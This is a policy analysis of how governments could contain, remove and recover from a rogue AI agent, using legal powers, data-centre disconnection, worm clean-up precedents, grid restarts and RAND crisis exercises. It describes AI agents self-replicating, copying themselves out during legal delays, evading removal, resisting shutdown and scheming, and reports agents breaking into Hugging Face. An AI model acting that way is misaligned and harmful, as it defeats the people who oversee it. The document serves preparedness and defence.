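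The utility has done nothing wrong, so lawyers need another basis for a court order requiring it to cut the power. The All Writs Act of 1789 allows federal courts to require outsiders to help carry out their orders. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI with surveillance. A utility could object that disconnection would put its other customers at risk, and resolving that objection might take longer than the three hours in the table.

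In twenty hours, an agent that can copy itself could send nine complete copies of a one-terabyte model at a billion bits a second. Heatmap likewise warns that disconnection could take long enough for a rogue agent to copy itself elsewhere.

In this example, the utility achieves almost nothing by disconnecting the site, because the generators start immediately and keep the agent running. To stop the agent before the generators run out of fuel, someone must get into the building and turn them off, but that person could also turn off the agent's machines directly and leave the other customers running. This helps to explain why Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". The important order is the one against the data centre's operator. Cutting grid power becomes useful if nobody can get in, because the generators will eventually run out of fuel.

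Colgan and colleagues diagnose the problem but do not propose a remedy. The example suggests that preparation should focus on the operator's decision at hour six. A contract could require operators to isolate a customer's machines when a named agency asks, and the law could protect them from liability if the alarm proved false. The agent would then stop at about hour seven, without action by a judge or a utility. Court papers prepared in advance would help if an operator still refused.

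### Bills before the US Congress

On 23 July 2026, two congressmen introduced a bill to let the US government stop AI models in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm". The sponsors, from both parties, cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In August Representative Ted Lieu, a supporter of the bill, said that Congress needed to pass a kill-switch bill within months, according to International Business Times' *AI Models Keep Going Rogue* (2026). Congress had not passed one by early December, and any bill still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

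Such a law would settle who may give the order, which could save the eight hours in court. It might not cover the agent in Colgan and colleagues' example, because officials might hesitate to call extorting money from hospitals catastrophic. The order would also have to reach a company that could carry it out, and the developer in the example could not.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, describes experts working through similar questions. Colgan and colleagues think the policy debate has focused too much on who decides and too little on how to carry out the decision. Both problems need solving. Congress can name a decision-maker, but engineers and data centre operators have to work out what to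 switch off.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

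A good reason to involve a judge is that a government able to switch off any company's computers could use that power against a critic or a competitor of its friends. But "imminent" and "catastrophic" are demanding tests, and evidence that meets them may come only when it is too late to act. They suit a measure that does great damage, such as banning a model that millions of people rely on. Isolating a few machines for a day does much less damage, so a lower standard of proof would make sense. A law could set different tests for different measures and have a judge review the less damaging ones afterwards.

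Even before the incidents of 2026, experts surveyed for RAND thought the US federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic harms from AI within five to ten years. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the survey, in which 24 US experts assessed the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures in January and February 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants give their views over several rounds, and by the third round the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories.

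The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising measures. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors last. This is weak evidence against a power to stop an escaped system, because the survey asked about reducing the probability of a catastrophe, whereas a containment power would be used after prevention had failed. Opinions may also have changed since early 2025. Still, the findings support steps that don't depend on Congress, such as an agreement between developers and data centre operators about emergency disconnection.

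### Duties to report and powers to stop

Several governments now require developers to report AI incidents to them, but these requirements do not allow officials to switch anything off.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that escaped quietly and had not yet hurt anyone might therefore fall outside the duty to report when it would be easiest to contain. The state can fine a developer that fails to report, but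 the law does not let it order a shutdown. An earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will require reports within 72 hours. That is much shorter than California's usual deadline, but in the invented order above, the generators would have run out of fuel before the 72 hours were up.

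These deadlines start only when a developer knows about an incident, and in Colgan and colleagues' example neither the developer nor the firm knows. Developers may also be slow to tell affected governments, as some were in 2026. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, and give developers' employees protected ways to raise concerns. They also want developers to set out in advance who must be told about a problem and when, and to practise this regularly, since a report achieves little if nobody has agreed how to respond to it.

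Under EU law, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline is five days if a model has copied its own weights out of the company's systems. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, under which it can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This would stop new customers from getting a dangerous model, but it would do little about a copy that its developer no longer controlled.

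China has broader powers over networks than over AI as such. The national emergency plan of February 2025 is a framework for every kind of disaster and sets out no procedure for stopping an AI system. It generally puts provincial authorities in charge of the most serious emergencies and leaves smaller ones to cities and counties. The Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to restrict communications temporarily in a particular region, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report major cybersecurity incidents within one hour.

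With these powers, China could probably order a regional network cut faster than the United States could. Even before the law existed, the Chinese government cut off most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after riots in 2009. That case is also a warning about how a government might use emergency powers.

The United Kingdom has wide general emergency powers, but none designed for AI. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, presumably including disconnecting a data centre. They must first show that an emergency threatens serious harm, that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30. No government has used this power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how quickly officials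 could draft the regulations and get a utility to comply. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, also warned in 2024 that the government had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. A British switch would have limited reach, because many of the models people in Britain use run in other countries. It could still stop an agent running in a British data centre, where an agent that had escaped from an American company might well end up.

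Chatham House recommends that governments prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under specified conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict what an AI system does, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. An automatic trigger would avoid an argument about whether an emergency had begun, but someone would have to define it, and Somani and colleagues found no agreement on what it should be.

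### Agreements between countries

A country's legal powers apply only within its borders. If the agent in the invented order moved to a data centre in Frankfurt at hour 15, while the lawyers were still drafting, the American judge's order would have no direct force there. German officials would have to repeat much of the process, because they would need to find the machines, check the American evidence and identify a legal power of their own.

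Chatham House argues that governments should draft agreements for such cases in advance, because they would not have time to negotiate during a crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had led work on a draft years before enough countries were ready to support it, which sped up the final agreement. For AI, a draft would have to set the main obligations and the means of enforcement, and leave room to adapt the details to the crisis.

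Governments could also agree on "red lines", events that would trigger a particular response. For example, if a model copied itself from one country to another, the first country might have to send the second its technical evidence within an hour. The second could agree to isolate the machines for a day while its own experts checked. The agreement should be easier to sign because neither government would have to accept the other's judgement permanently.

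Some of this could happen without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis, and Chatham House suggests extending them to financial shocks caused by AI. Chatham House also proposes emergency hotlines between governments and rapid-response teams drawn from the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up. These institutes already test models together and have agreements with leading developers. Few have legal authority to order a shutdown, so their experts could advise on which machines to isolate but would need someone else to give the order.

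The Kigali Amendment is an encouraging precedent for drafting early, but a poor guide to how quickly governments would have to respond. Countries had years to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, whereas a government might have only hours to act on a foreign request to disconnect a data centre. It would also have to trust that the request was genuine. A false alarm could shut down a competitor's business, and the evidence for the request might reveal secrets about either country's cyber defences.

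For these reasons, Chatham House considers joint teams of allied countries the most feasible place to start. Allies already share intelligence and have some basis for trusting one another's warnings. But an agreement among allies would not cover suitable data centres in other countries, and an AI agent that could choose where to run would have reason to move to them.

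## Removing a contained system and restoring services: past cases and models

If two governments agree to isolate a data centre for a day, the isolation contains an AI system only for that day. Someone has to neutralise the system before the governments reconnect the machines. Otherwise, Gruetzemacher warns, surviving copies would bring back almost all of the danger.

Removing the system may also not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If an AI agent has placed forged orders with a hundred suppliers, deleting the agent doesn't cancel the orders, so people would still have to find and undo its work.

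### Why removal has to be nearly complete

Suppose a system has left copies of itself on 10,000 machines, and any one copy could restart it (the numbers are invented). A cleaning tool that works on 99.9% of machines would leave about ten copies. To have a 99% chance of removing every copy, the tool could fail on no more than about one machine in a million.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered rogue AI agents of a kind that did not yet exist. They found no decisive barrier to such agents spreading on a large scale, and expected the authorities to have difficulty shutting down copies in many different places.

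Later assessments mostly agree that removal could be difficult, and AI models have come closer to having the abilities that would make it so. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that people could easily find and switch off a system in a few data centres, but that tracking down one running on many consumer devices could be "effectively impossible". In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that models could not reliably carry out key steps of copying themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside four leading companies and concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected these deployments to become substantially more robust within months.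 By October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) were warning in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a small self-copying model would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off, although it might spread slowly.

It is also unclear who would remove agents that belong to many companies, since no single organisation can reach them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that copies a company believed it had retired could keep running without oversight.

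A government that deleted every copy of a model might still be unable to prove it to other governments. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of a model's weights "an unsolved problem". Ordinary training already leaves many copies on different chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Governments that doubted the deletion could keep their own networks closed to that country, or secretly keep a copy in case it had done the same.

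These assessments are mainly about what AI systems can do. The closest evidence of how well people can clean up comes from computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers without human help.

### Conficker: contained in months, still present after six years

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites reports that the worm infected between 7 and 15 million machines.

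The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of computers that the program's author could control remotely. Every day they tried to contact 250 new internet addresses for instructions. Researchers worked out how the program chose these addresses, so defenders could register or block them before the author used them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to do this without an official sponsor.

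The author responded in February 2009 with a version that would choose from 50,000 addresses a day, starting on 1 April. The defenders had less than three weeks to win the cooperation of address registries in more than 100 countries, and they blocked most of the new addresses. But they made small errors in March that let the author reach part of the botnet, and nearly a million machines received the new version. In April some of these machines began showing their owners offers for fake antivirus software at $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it.

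Still, the containment largely worked. The author lost control of most of the machines and eventually abandoned them. Removal went much worse, and members of the group told the Rendon Group it was their biggest failure.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured how slowly the infections disappeared. Infected machines kept contacting addresses that the defenders now controlled, which gave the researchers almost six years of records. One computer can appear under many internet addresses, so the 223 million addresses recorded in 2009 far exceed the number of infected computers. After correcting for this, the researchers found that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In the median country, the number fell by only about 37% a year. At that rate, it would take about 15 years to fall to a thousandth of its starting level.

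Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers contact customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that these centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. Timing may be part of the reason, since staff at the German centre said much of the country's response came before the centre opened. Clean-up also seemed slower than the replacement of old Windows XP computers, so many infections may have ended only when people threw the machine away.

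One possible explanation is that some internet providers saw no urgent reason to clean machines that nobody could command any more. Successful containment may therefore have weakened the motive for removal. The same could happen after an AI incident, once services were running again and the system had been quiet for a few months. Governments could guard against this by paying for the clean-up in advance, or by allowing full reconnection only once it is done.

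### How far the comparison with worms holds

Conficker relied on its author to change its behaviour, and each new version was partly a response to what the defenders had done. An AI adversary might not need an author to do this. It might also never stop resisting removal, whereas most of the records on Conficker's clean-up come from years when nobody was trying to stop the clean-up. In that respect, a decline of 37% a year is probably an optimistic estimate for removing an AI adversary.

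Other differences favour the defenders. A capable AI model is much larger than a worm and needs far more computing power, so for now fewer machines can run it and their owners are more likely to notice. People would also presumably try harder to remove a rogue AI than an abandoned botnet, which few owners of infected computers knew about.

Removing a program from infected machines is not enough if someone can put it back. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a large criminal botnet. In April they used those servers to make infected computers uninstall the malware. By November criminals had rebuilt Emotet with the help of another botnet. Similarly, an AI system could return after every running copy had been deleted if someone still had the weights and was willing to run them.

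### How Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya

By contrast, Maersk, the Danish shipping company, got rid of its infection quickly but had to rebuild almost everything the infection had affected.

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It made the contents of computers permanently unreadable and moved through company networks too fast for people to contain it. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military, and the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. At Maersk, the malware disabled the booking system and 17 of the company's 76 port terminals, and lorries queued at gates that would not open.

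Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. During that time, they handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand. The company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

The journalist Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired* shows how much the recovery depended on luck. Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the machines that record who may use the network and what they may do. The company had about 150 of these, which were supposed to back each other up. NotPetya wiped all but one, in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data and nobody in the office there had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and gave it to a colleague, who took it to England.

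Maersk's emergency centre in England accepted no equipment that had been in use before the attack, in case it infected the new network. The company bought new laptops, brought in up to 200 consultants and took bookings by personal email and WhatsApp. Some staff kept working on the rebuilding for almost two months.

This method suits an AI incident better than the attempts to clean Conficker from one machine at a time, because people who start again from equipment and data they trust don't have to find every hidden copy of the system. But they need a backup from before the system got in, and after a slow or secret intrusion they might not know which backups are old enough.

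Maersk also recovered while almost everything else still worked. Shops had laptops to sell, planes were flying and phone networks were running. If thousands of companies had to rebuild at the same time, they would compete for the same engineers and equipment, and after a broad network shutdown they might struggle even to place an order. The ten-day recovery is therefore better evidence of what one well-funded company can do than of how long a whole country would take.

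### AI tools for removing a rogue AI

Two speculative AI tools might remove a rogue AI faster. Vermeer considers them alongside internet shutdowns and nuclear pulses.

The first, "digital vermin", would be programs that take computing power away from the rogue AI by copying themselves onto the machines it uses and running useless calculations there. Vermeer compares them to an invasive pest released into an ecosystem that another species is taking over. They would have to keep modifying themselves to survive in new surroundings and evade removal by the rogue AI. Vermeer is unsure whether they could compete with a very capable opponent.

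The second is a "hunter/killer AI", which would look for the rogue AI on infected systems and delete it. It would need to be a skilled attacker and strong enough to defeat an adversary that adapts, but it would have to stay under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that had to wait for a person to approve each step might be too slow, while one with as much freedom as the rogue AI could go rogue too.

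The hunter might have an important advantage in computing power. A rogue AI would have to gather it from hacked machines, whereas governments could give the hunter whole data centres. If more computing power makes a system more capable, this might compensate for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control.

Digital vermin could also get out of control. Vermeer would prefer them to have a built-in kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis. But he considers it optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it against the vermin. Without a switch, people would be left with a second population of self-copying programs designed to be hard to remove. The Conficker worm, which could not even modify itself, was still on nearly a million machines after six years.

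In August 2003, someone released Welchia, a worm that deleted the Blaster worm from Windows computers and then tried to install Microsoft's repair. It generated so much traffic while searching for machines that it disrupted networks it was supposed to help, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. Welchia worked as designed, and the damage came from running on too many machines at once, so a tool could cause serious harm without having any goals of its own.

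Gruetzemacher thinks both tools would be more useful for neutralisation than for containment, because a shutdown can cut a system off from the infrastructure it needs more quickly than they can. Using them after containment should also be safer. Responders could release a hunter inside a network they had already closed, check what it did, and stop it if it misbehaved. The closed network would limit the damage from a mistake, but also the number of infected machines the hunter could reach.

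Another possibility is a removal tool that cannot copy itself. Microsoft already distributes one through ordinary Windows updates, with the owner's permission. Such a tool is somewhat slower and reaches fewer computers, since those that don't install updates are often the infected ones. But people can stop distributing it at any time, so it is much less likely to become a threat.

### Food after a loss of electricity and industry

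If removal took weeks and the authorities had to keep power stations or factories shut down in the meantime, the shutdown could become the larger emergency. The harm from a shutdown affects whether leaders dare to order it and how much a society has to recover from.

The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, with several colleagues, have studied how to feed people after a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, which they think a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a cyberattack could cause. Modern farms depend on factories for fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, but *Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled* (2016) concludes that feeding everyone would still be technically feasible.

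*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), by Moersdorf, Denkenberger, Jehn and colleagues, estimates how much crop yields would fall without industrial supplies, based on how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat vary with the use of fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and irrigation. In the first year, while farmers could still ration existing stocks, worldwide yields would fall by 15 to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, the fall would be 35 to 48%.

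In *Food Trade Disruption after Global Catastrophes*, Jehn and colleagues (2025) then modelled international trade in the same four crops, which supply about 60% of the calories people eat. In their model, most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their imports after a global loss of infrastructure. After a nuclear war that darkened the sky, most would lose between half and all of their imports, because the war would hit the main exporters especially hard.

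A 40% smaller harvest would not have to mean that 40% of people starved, because much of the world's crop goes to animal feed and other uses. Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people eat 55% of the world's crop calories directly, while 36% goes to animal feed and 9% to biofuel and other uses. If all crops lost 40%, the remaining 60% would slightly exceed what people now eat directly. At a loss of 48%, there would be too little, and people would also have lost much of their meat, milk and eggs. To prevent starvation, governments would have to stop farmers feeding grain to animals almost immediately and get it to where people needed it.

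That last step is the least certain. The trade model covers only the effect of smaller harvests and assumes that ships and ports can still move the remaining food, which they might not be able to do without electricity and fuel. The finding that everyone could be fed shows only that this is physically possible, not that governments would organise it in time.

However, these models describe a loss lasting a year or more, and most emergency shutdowns would presumably be shorter. A two-week shutdown would hardly affect crops unless it came at planting or harvest time. The immediate problem would be distribution, because supermarkets typically hold only a few days' stock, and refrigerators, fuel pumps and card payments all need electricity. Water could run out before food. For short shutdowns, local stores of food and of fuel for water pumps would therefore help more than plans for farming without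 industry.

Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start preparing because much of the research already exists. He adds that no country has acted on it.

### Restarting a power grid from nothing

How long people would need those stores depends partly on how quickly engineers could restart the grid. They can't simply switch everything back on, because most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and control systems. Bringing a grid back without outside help is called a black start, and it happens in stages:

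1. A few power stations start by themselves. These are often hydroelectric plants, which need only a small generator or battery to open their water gates.
2. Operators send this power along selected lines to larger stations so that they can start too.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks. Supply and demand have to match almost exactly from one moment to the next, and too large a block could shut everything down again.
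4. As separate parts of the grid come back to life, operators match their voltage and timing and join them together.

The third stage is hard because fridges, heaters and water tanks all start working at the same time after a long outage, so a neighbourhood may draw far more power than usual.

Spain and Portugal had to restart their power grids after a blackout on 28 April 2025. The power failed at 12.33 p.m. Spanish time, and both countries had their main transmission lines working again by about four the next morning. Their equipment was undamaged, and Spain could draw on power from France and Morocco, whereas neighbouring countries would have no power to send after a worldwide shutdown.

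The power stations meant to restart a grid can also fail. In February 2021, a freeze brought the Texas grid within five minutes of a complete collapse. The cold also disabled part of the plan for recovering from one. Nine of the 13 generators that operators would have relied on first for a black start had problems at some point during the storm, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

In an AI incident, people might no longer be able to trust their control systems. DARPA, the US military research agency, ran an exercise on a similar problem in November 2018 on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Engineers had to restart a small grid that had supposedly been dead for weeks, while a team of hackers kept attacking it. The engineers could not rely on their normal monitoring equipment, so they needed independent sensors to tell which lines were live. The exercise was a useful test of the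 method, though on a tiny grid and against human attackers.

A deliberate shutdown should be easier to reverse than an accidental one, because operators can prepare for the restart. They could keep some hydroelectric plants ready and recharge the batteries that operate substation switches, which otherwise tend to run down within a day or so. They could also decide what to reconnect first. Hospitals and water pumps might get power in the first hours, while large data centres stayed off until inspectors had cleared them. Operators could not keep small data centres off in this way if they shared a line with other customers.

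How long restoration takes depends largely on whether the shutdown or the AI system has damaged anything. An intact grid might be running again within days. Replacing a large power transformer can take two years or more, so a country that lost many of them could face the long outage in the food models.

### What a good recovery would restore

By Gruetzemacher's test, a good recovery would keep later choices open, restore accountable government, include lessons from the incident and avoid making the next incident harder to deal with.

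Suppose two countries lose their electricity in an emergency shutdown. The first restores power in a week, after giving one company's AI system permanent control of the grid and extending emergency rule with no end date. The second takes three weeks, but its own engineers run the grid, its parliament is sitting again, and it could order another shutdown if it had to. By Gruetzemacher's test, the second country has recovered better, even though it took longer.

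But people could die in those two extra weeks, and Gruetzemacher does not say how much delay a better recovery would be worth. His test is most useful where applying it causes no delay. For example, emergency powers can have an expiry date from the start, as they do under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. Officials can record who ordered what, so that a court or inquiry can examine it afterwards. Engineers can make sure that people can still shut down restored power stations by hand.

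The test is harder to pass when nobody can be sure the system has been neutralised. Gruetzemacher points out that one sure way to keep a system contained is never to lift some restrictions, such as a network cut. But a government that cannot prove the system is gone then has a permanent reason to control who may communicate. The public would have trouble telling whether the government sincerely believed in the danger or just found the powers convenient. Regular votes on whether to keep the restrictions would help, as would giving outside experts access to the evidence.

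Plans for keeping a government running in a catastrophe already exist, but Gruetzemacher doubts they would work on this scale. They also focus mostly on ensuring that somebody is in charge. To pass his test, a country would also need plans to get its courts, legislature and elections working again.

Learning from an incident may be the easiest requirement to meet, at least while memories are fresh. According to Greenberg, Maersk had approved and budgeted for better network security before NotPetya, but senior managers' bonuses did not depend on it and the work stalled. After the attack, the company approved almost every security measure its staff asked for.

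## Crisis exercises: recognising a loss of control and deciding what to do

Maersk discovered gaps in its security through a real attack, but a crisis exercise can reveal such gaps with less harm. People play the officials who would have to deal with an emergency, and the organisers record where they get stuck. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND built around a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

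### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which advises the president on major security crises. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and led the discussion.

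In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. A fictional intelligence report described similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players had to recommend a response. They could consider military action against states that seemed to be involved, or shutting down digital systems in case AI agents were spreading through them.

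The second turn was set a week later, when the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. In every run, the players wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

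All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, switch essential services to backups, and cooperate with other countries, including China. Two groups also discussed what civilians should do, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought people might have to help defend the country, perhaps by destroying dangerous robots and vehicles. Others feared civilians would wreck machines the responders needed.

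Every group's plan depended on coordinating quickly with companies and foreign governments, but only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Exercises are good at exposing gaps like this, because a plan can look complete until someone asks how the people involved would communicate.

### Why attribution mattered most

The players' recommendations depended above all on attribution, meaning who they thought had carried out the attack.

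| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads further | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in closing networks at the same time. A wrong guess about who was behind an attack could therefore be worse than a slow response. If the government prepared for war with China over an attack by a rogue AI, it would alienate a country whose help it needed while the AI kept spreading. A criminal gang would probably be closer to the terrorist case, since the police would need help from whichever country the gang was operating in.

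The players wanted attribution to establish both where the AI agents came from and whether anyone meant them to attack. Knowing which company developed a model doesn't show whether an attack was intended, because a criminal could be running the model, or a government could have lost control of an agent it had deployed.

Much of the evidence would be privately held. Smith and colleagues note that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour, and that most people with the skills to analyse it work for AI companies. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly announced that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). That was fairly quick,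 but OpenAI was cooperating. Identifying the model responsible might take much longer if its developer was in a hostile country or did not know that it had escaped.

Other governments would be asking the same questions. If the agents turned out to be American, the United States would have to ask China to help contain an American product, and China might suspect a disguised attack. In all four runs, the players wished the United States already had a private channel to the Chinese government and had used it to discuss rogue AI. Setting one up during the crisis would be much harder.

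During an emergency, responders mainly need to know whether anyone can still call off the AI agents. Finding out who is to blame is a separate task. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) argues that talk of AI being out of control hides human decisions. In the OpenAI case, people had lowered the model's safety limits and given the agents a tool that let them reach the internet. Those decisions matter when working out who should pay and what to change.

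The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government might still regret isolating a data centre, because this harms the centre's customers. But these measures would let it act in the days before attribution without assuming who the enemy was.

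When the players could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive and disruptive action. A government that did not know who or what was behind an attack might therefore be tempted to act drastically just when it was most likely to choose the wrong target.

### What the players found missing

Smith and colleagues drew up a list of seven capabilities that the players wanted:

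- shutting down particular vehicles, robots and control systems, together with the companies that make and run them
- analysing an AI system quickly, including its origin and whether an attack was deliberate
- deterring other states from exploiting the crisis
- counterattacking against a rogue AI
- communicating over channels the AI had not compromised
- switching finance, food supply and health care to backup systems
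- contacting China privately about a rogue AI

The players also wanted plans for public messaging, diplomacy, targeted shutdowns and continuing to develop AI defences while under attack, and rules of engagement for a non-human adversary.

For the first item on the list, the players did not know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut them down selectively. Many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since compromised software might ignore a shutdown command, but others worried about security and civil rights. Even with working switches, US officials have no clear legal power to order such a shutdown quickly.

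The list records what people wanted, but the exercise did not test whether any of it would work. For example, players in a two-hour meeting could hardly have discovered the obstacles to using an electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer, who helped write the report on the exercise, found in his separate engineering study.

The players could not learn from the consequences of their decisions either, because RAND had written both turns in advance. A group that isolated every suspect data centre in the first turn would still find in the second that the agents had spread worldwide. RAND says that in future runs it may give players some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution. Those runs could show whether better information changes players' decisions, but not whether anyone could get it in time.

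### How the scenario shapes the result

RAND's emphasis on attribution comes partly from the design of its exercise, which withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked the players how they would deal with the uncertainty. The finding that the responses conflict is more robust, because conflicting responses would be a problem in any crisis with several suspects.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which the Washington think tank had members of two House committees play the US government during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations chose China's moves. Because China was the adversary from the start, the exercise could reveal weaknesses in how the United States responds to China, but not the risk that officials might blame China for something a rogue AI had done.

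An April 2025 exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) used a more ambiguous scenario. Participants received uncertain intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. They then had to consider that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such a situation, and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one.

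Some official preparation was under way. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held with companies and foreign partners to prepare a playbook on AI security incidents. But the playbook was to cover how these groups would share information and work together, which is only part of what the players in Robot Insurgency needed.

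Who takes part also matters. Of the 50 players in RAND's four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. The players in the fourth run were all officials, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. The groups agreed on much despite these differences, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they all faced nearly the same scenario, and RAND's staff compiled the results, including capabilities that the players had only implied they needed. Four runs are also too few to tell whether officials and analysts decide differently.

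### How warning indicators are meant to work

In Robot Insurgency, the players learn in the second turn that AI agents are out of control. In a real crisis, someone would have to work this out. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed doing so with a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops or equipment, and then watch for it.

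The method distinguishes an indicator, which is a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it is happening. The Institute proposes seven indicators for AI:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
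- goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that works in training but is not the one its developers intended
- drift, or a gradual loss of safe behaviour

It then sorts the evidence into levels of risk:

| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or testing |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
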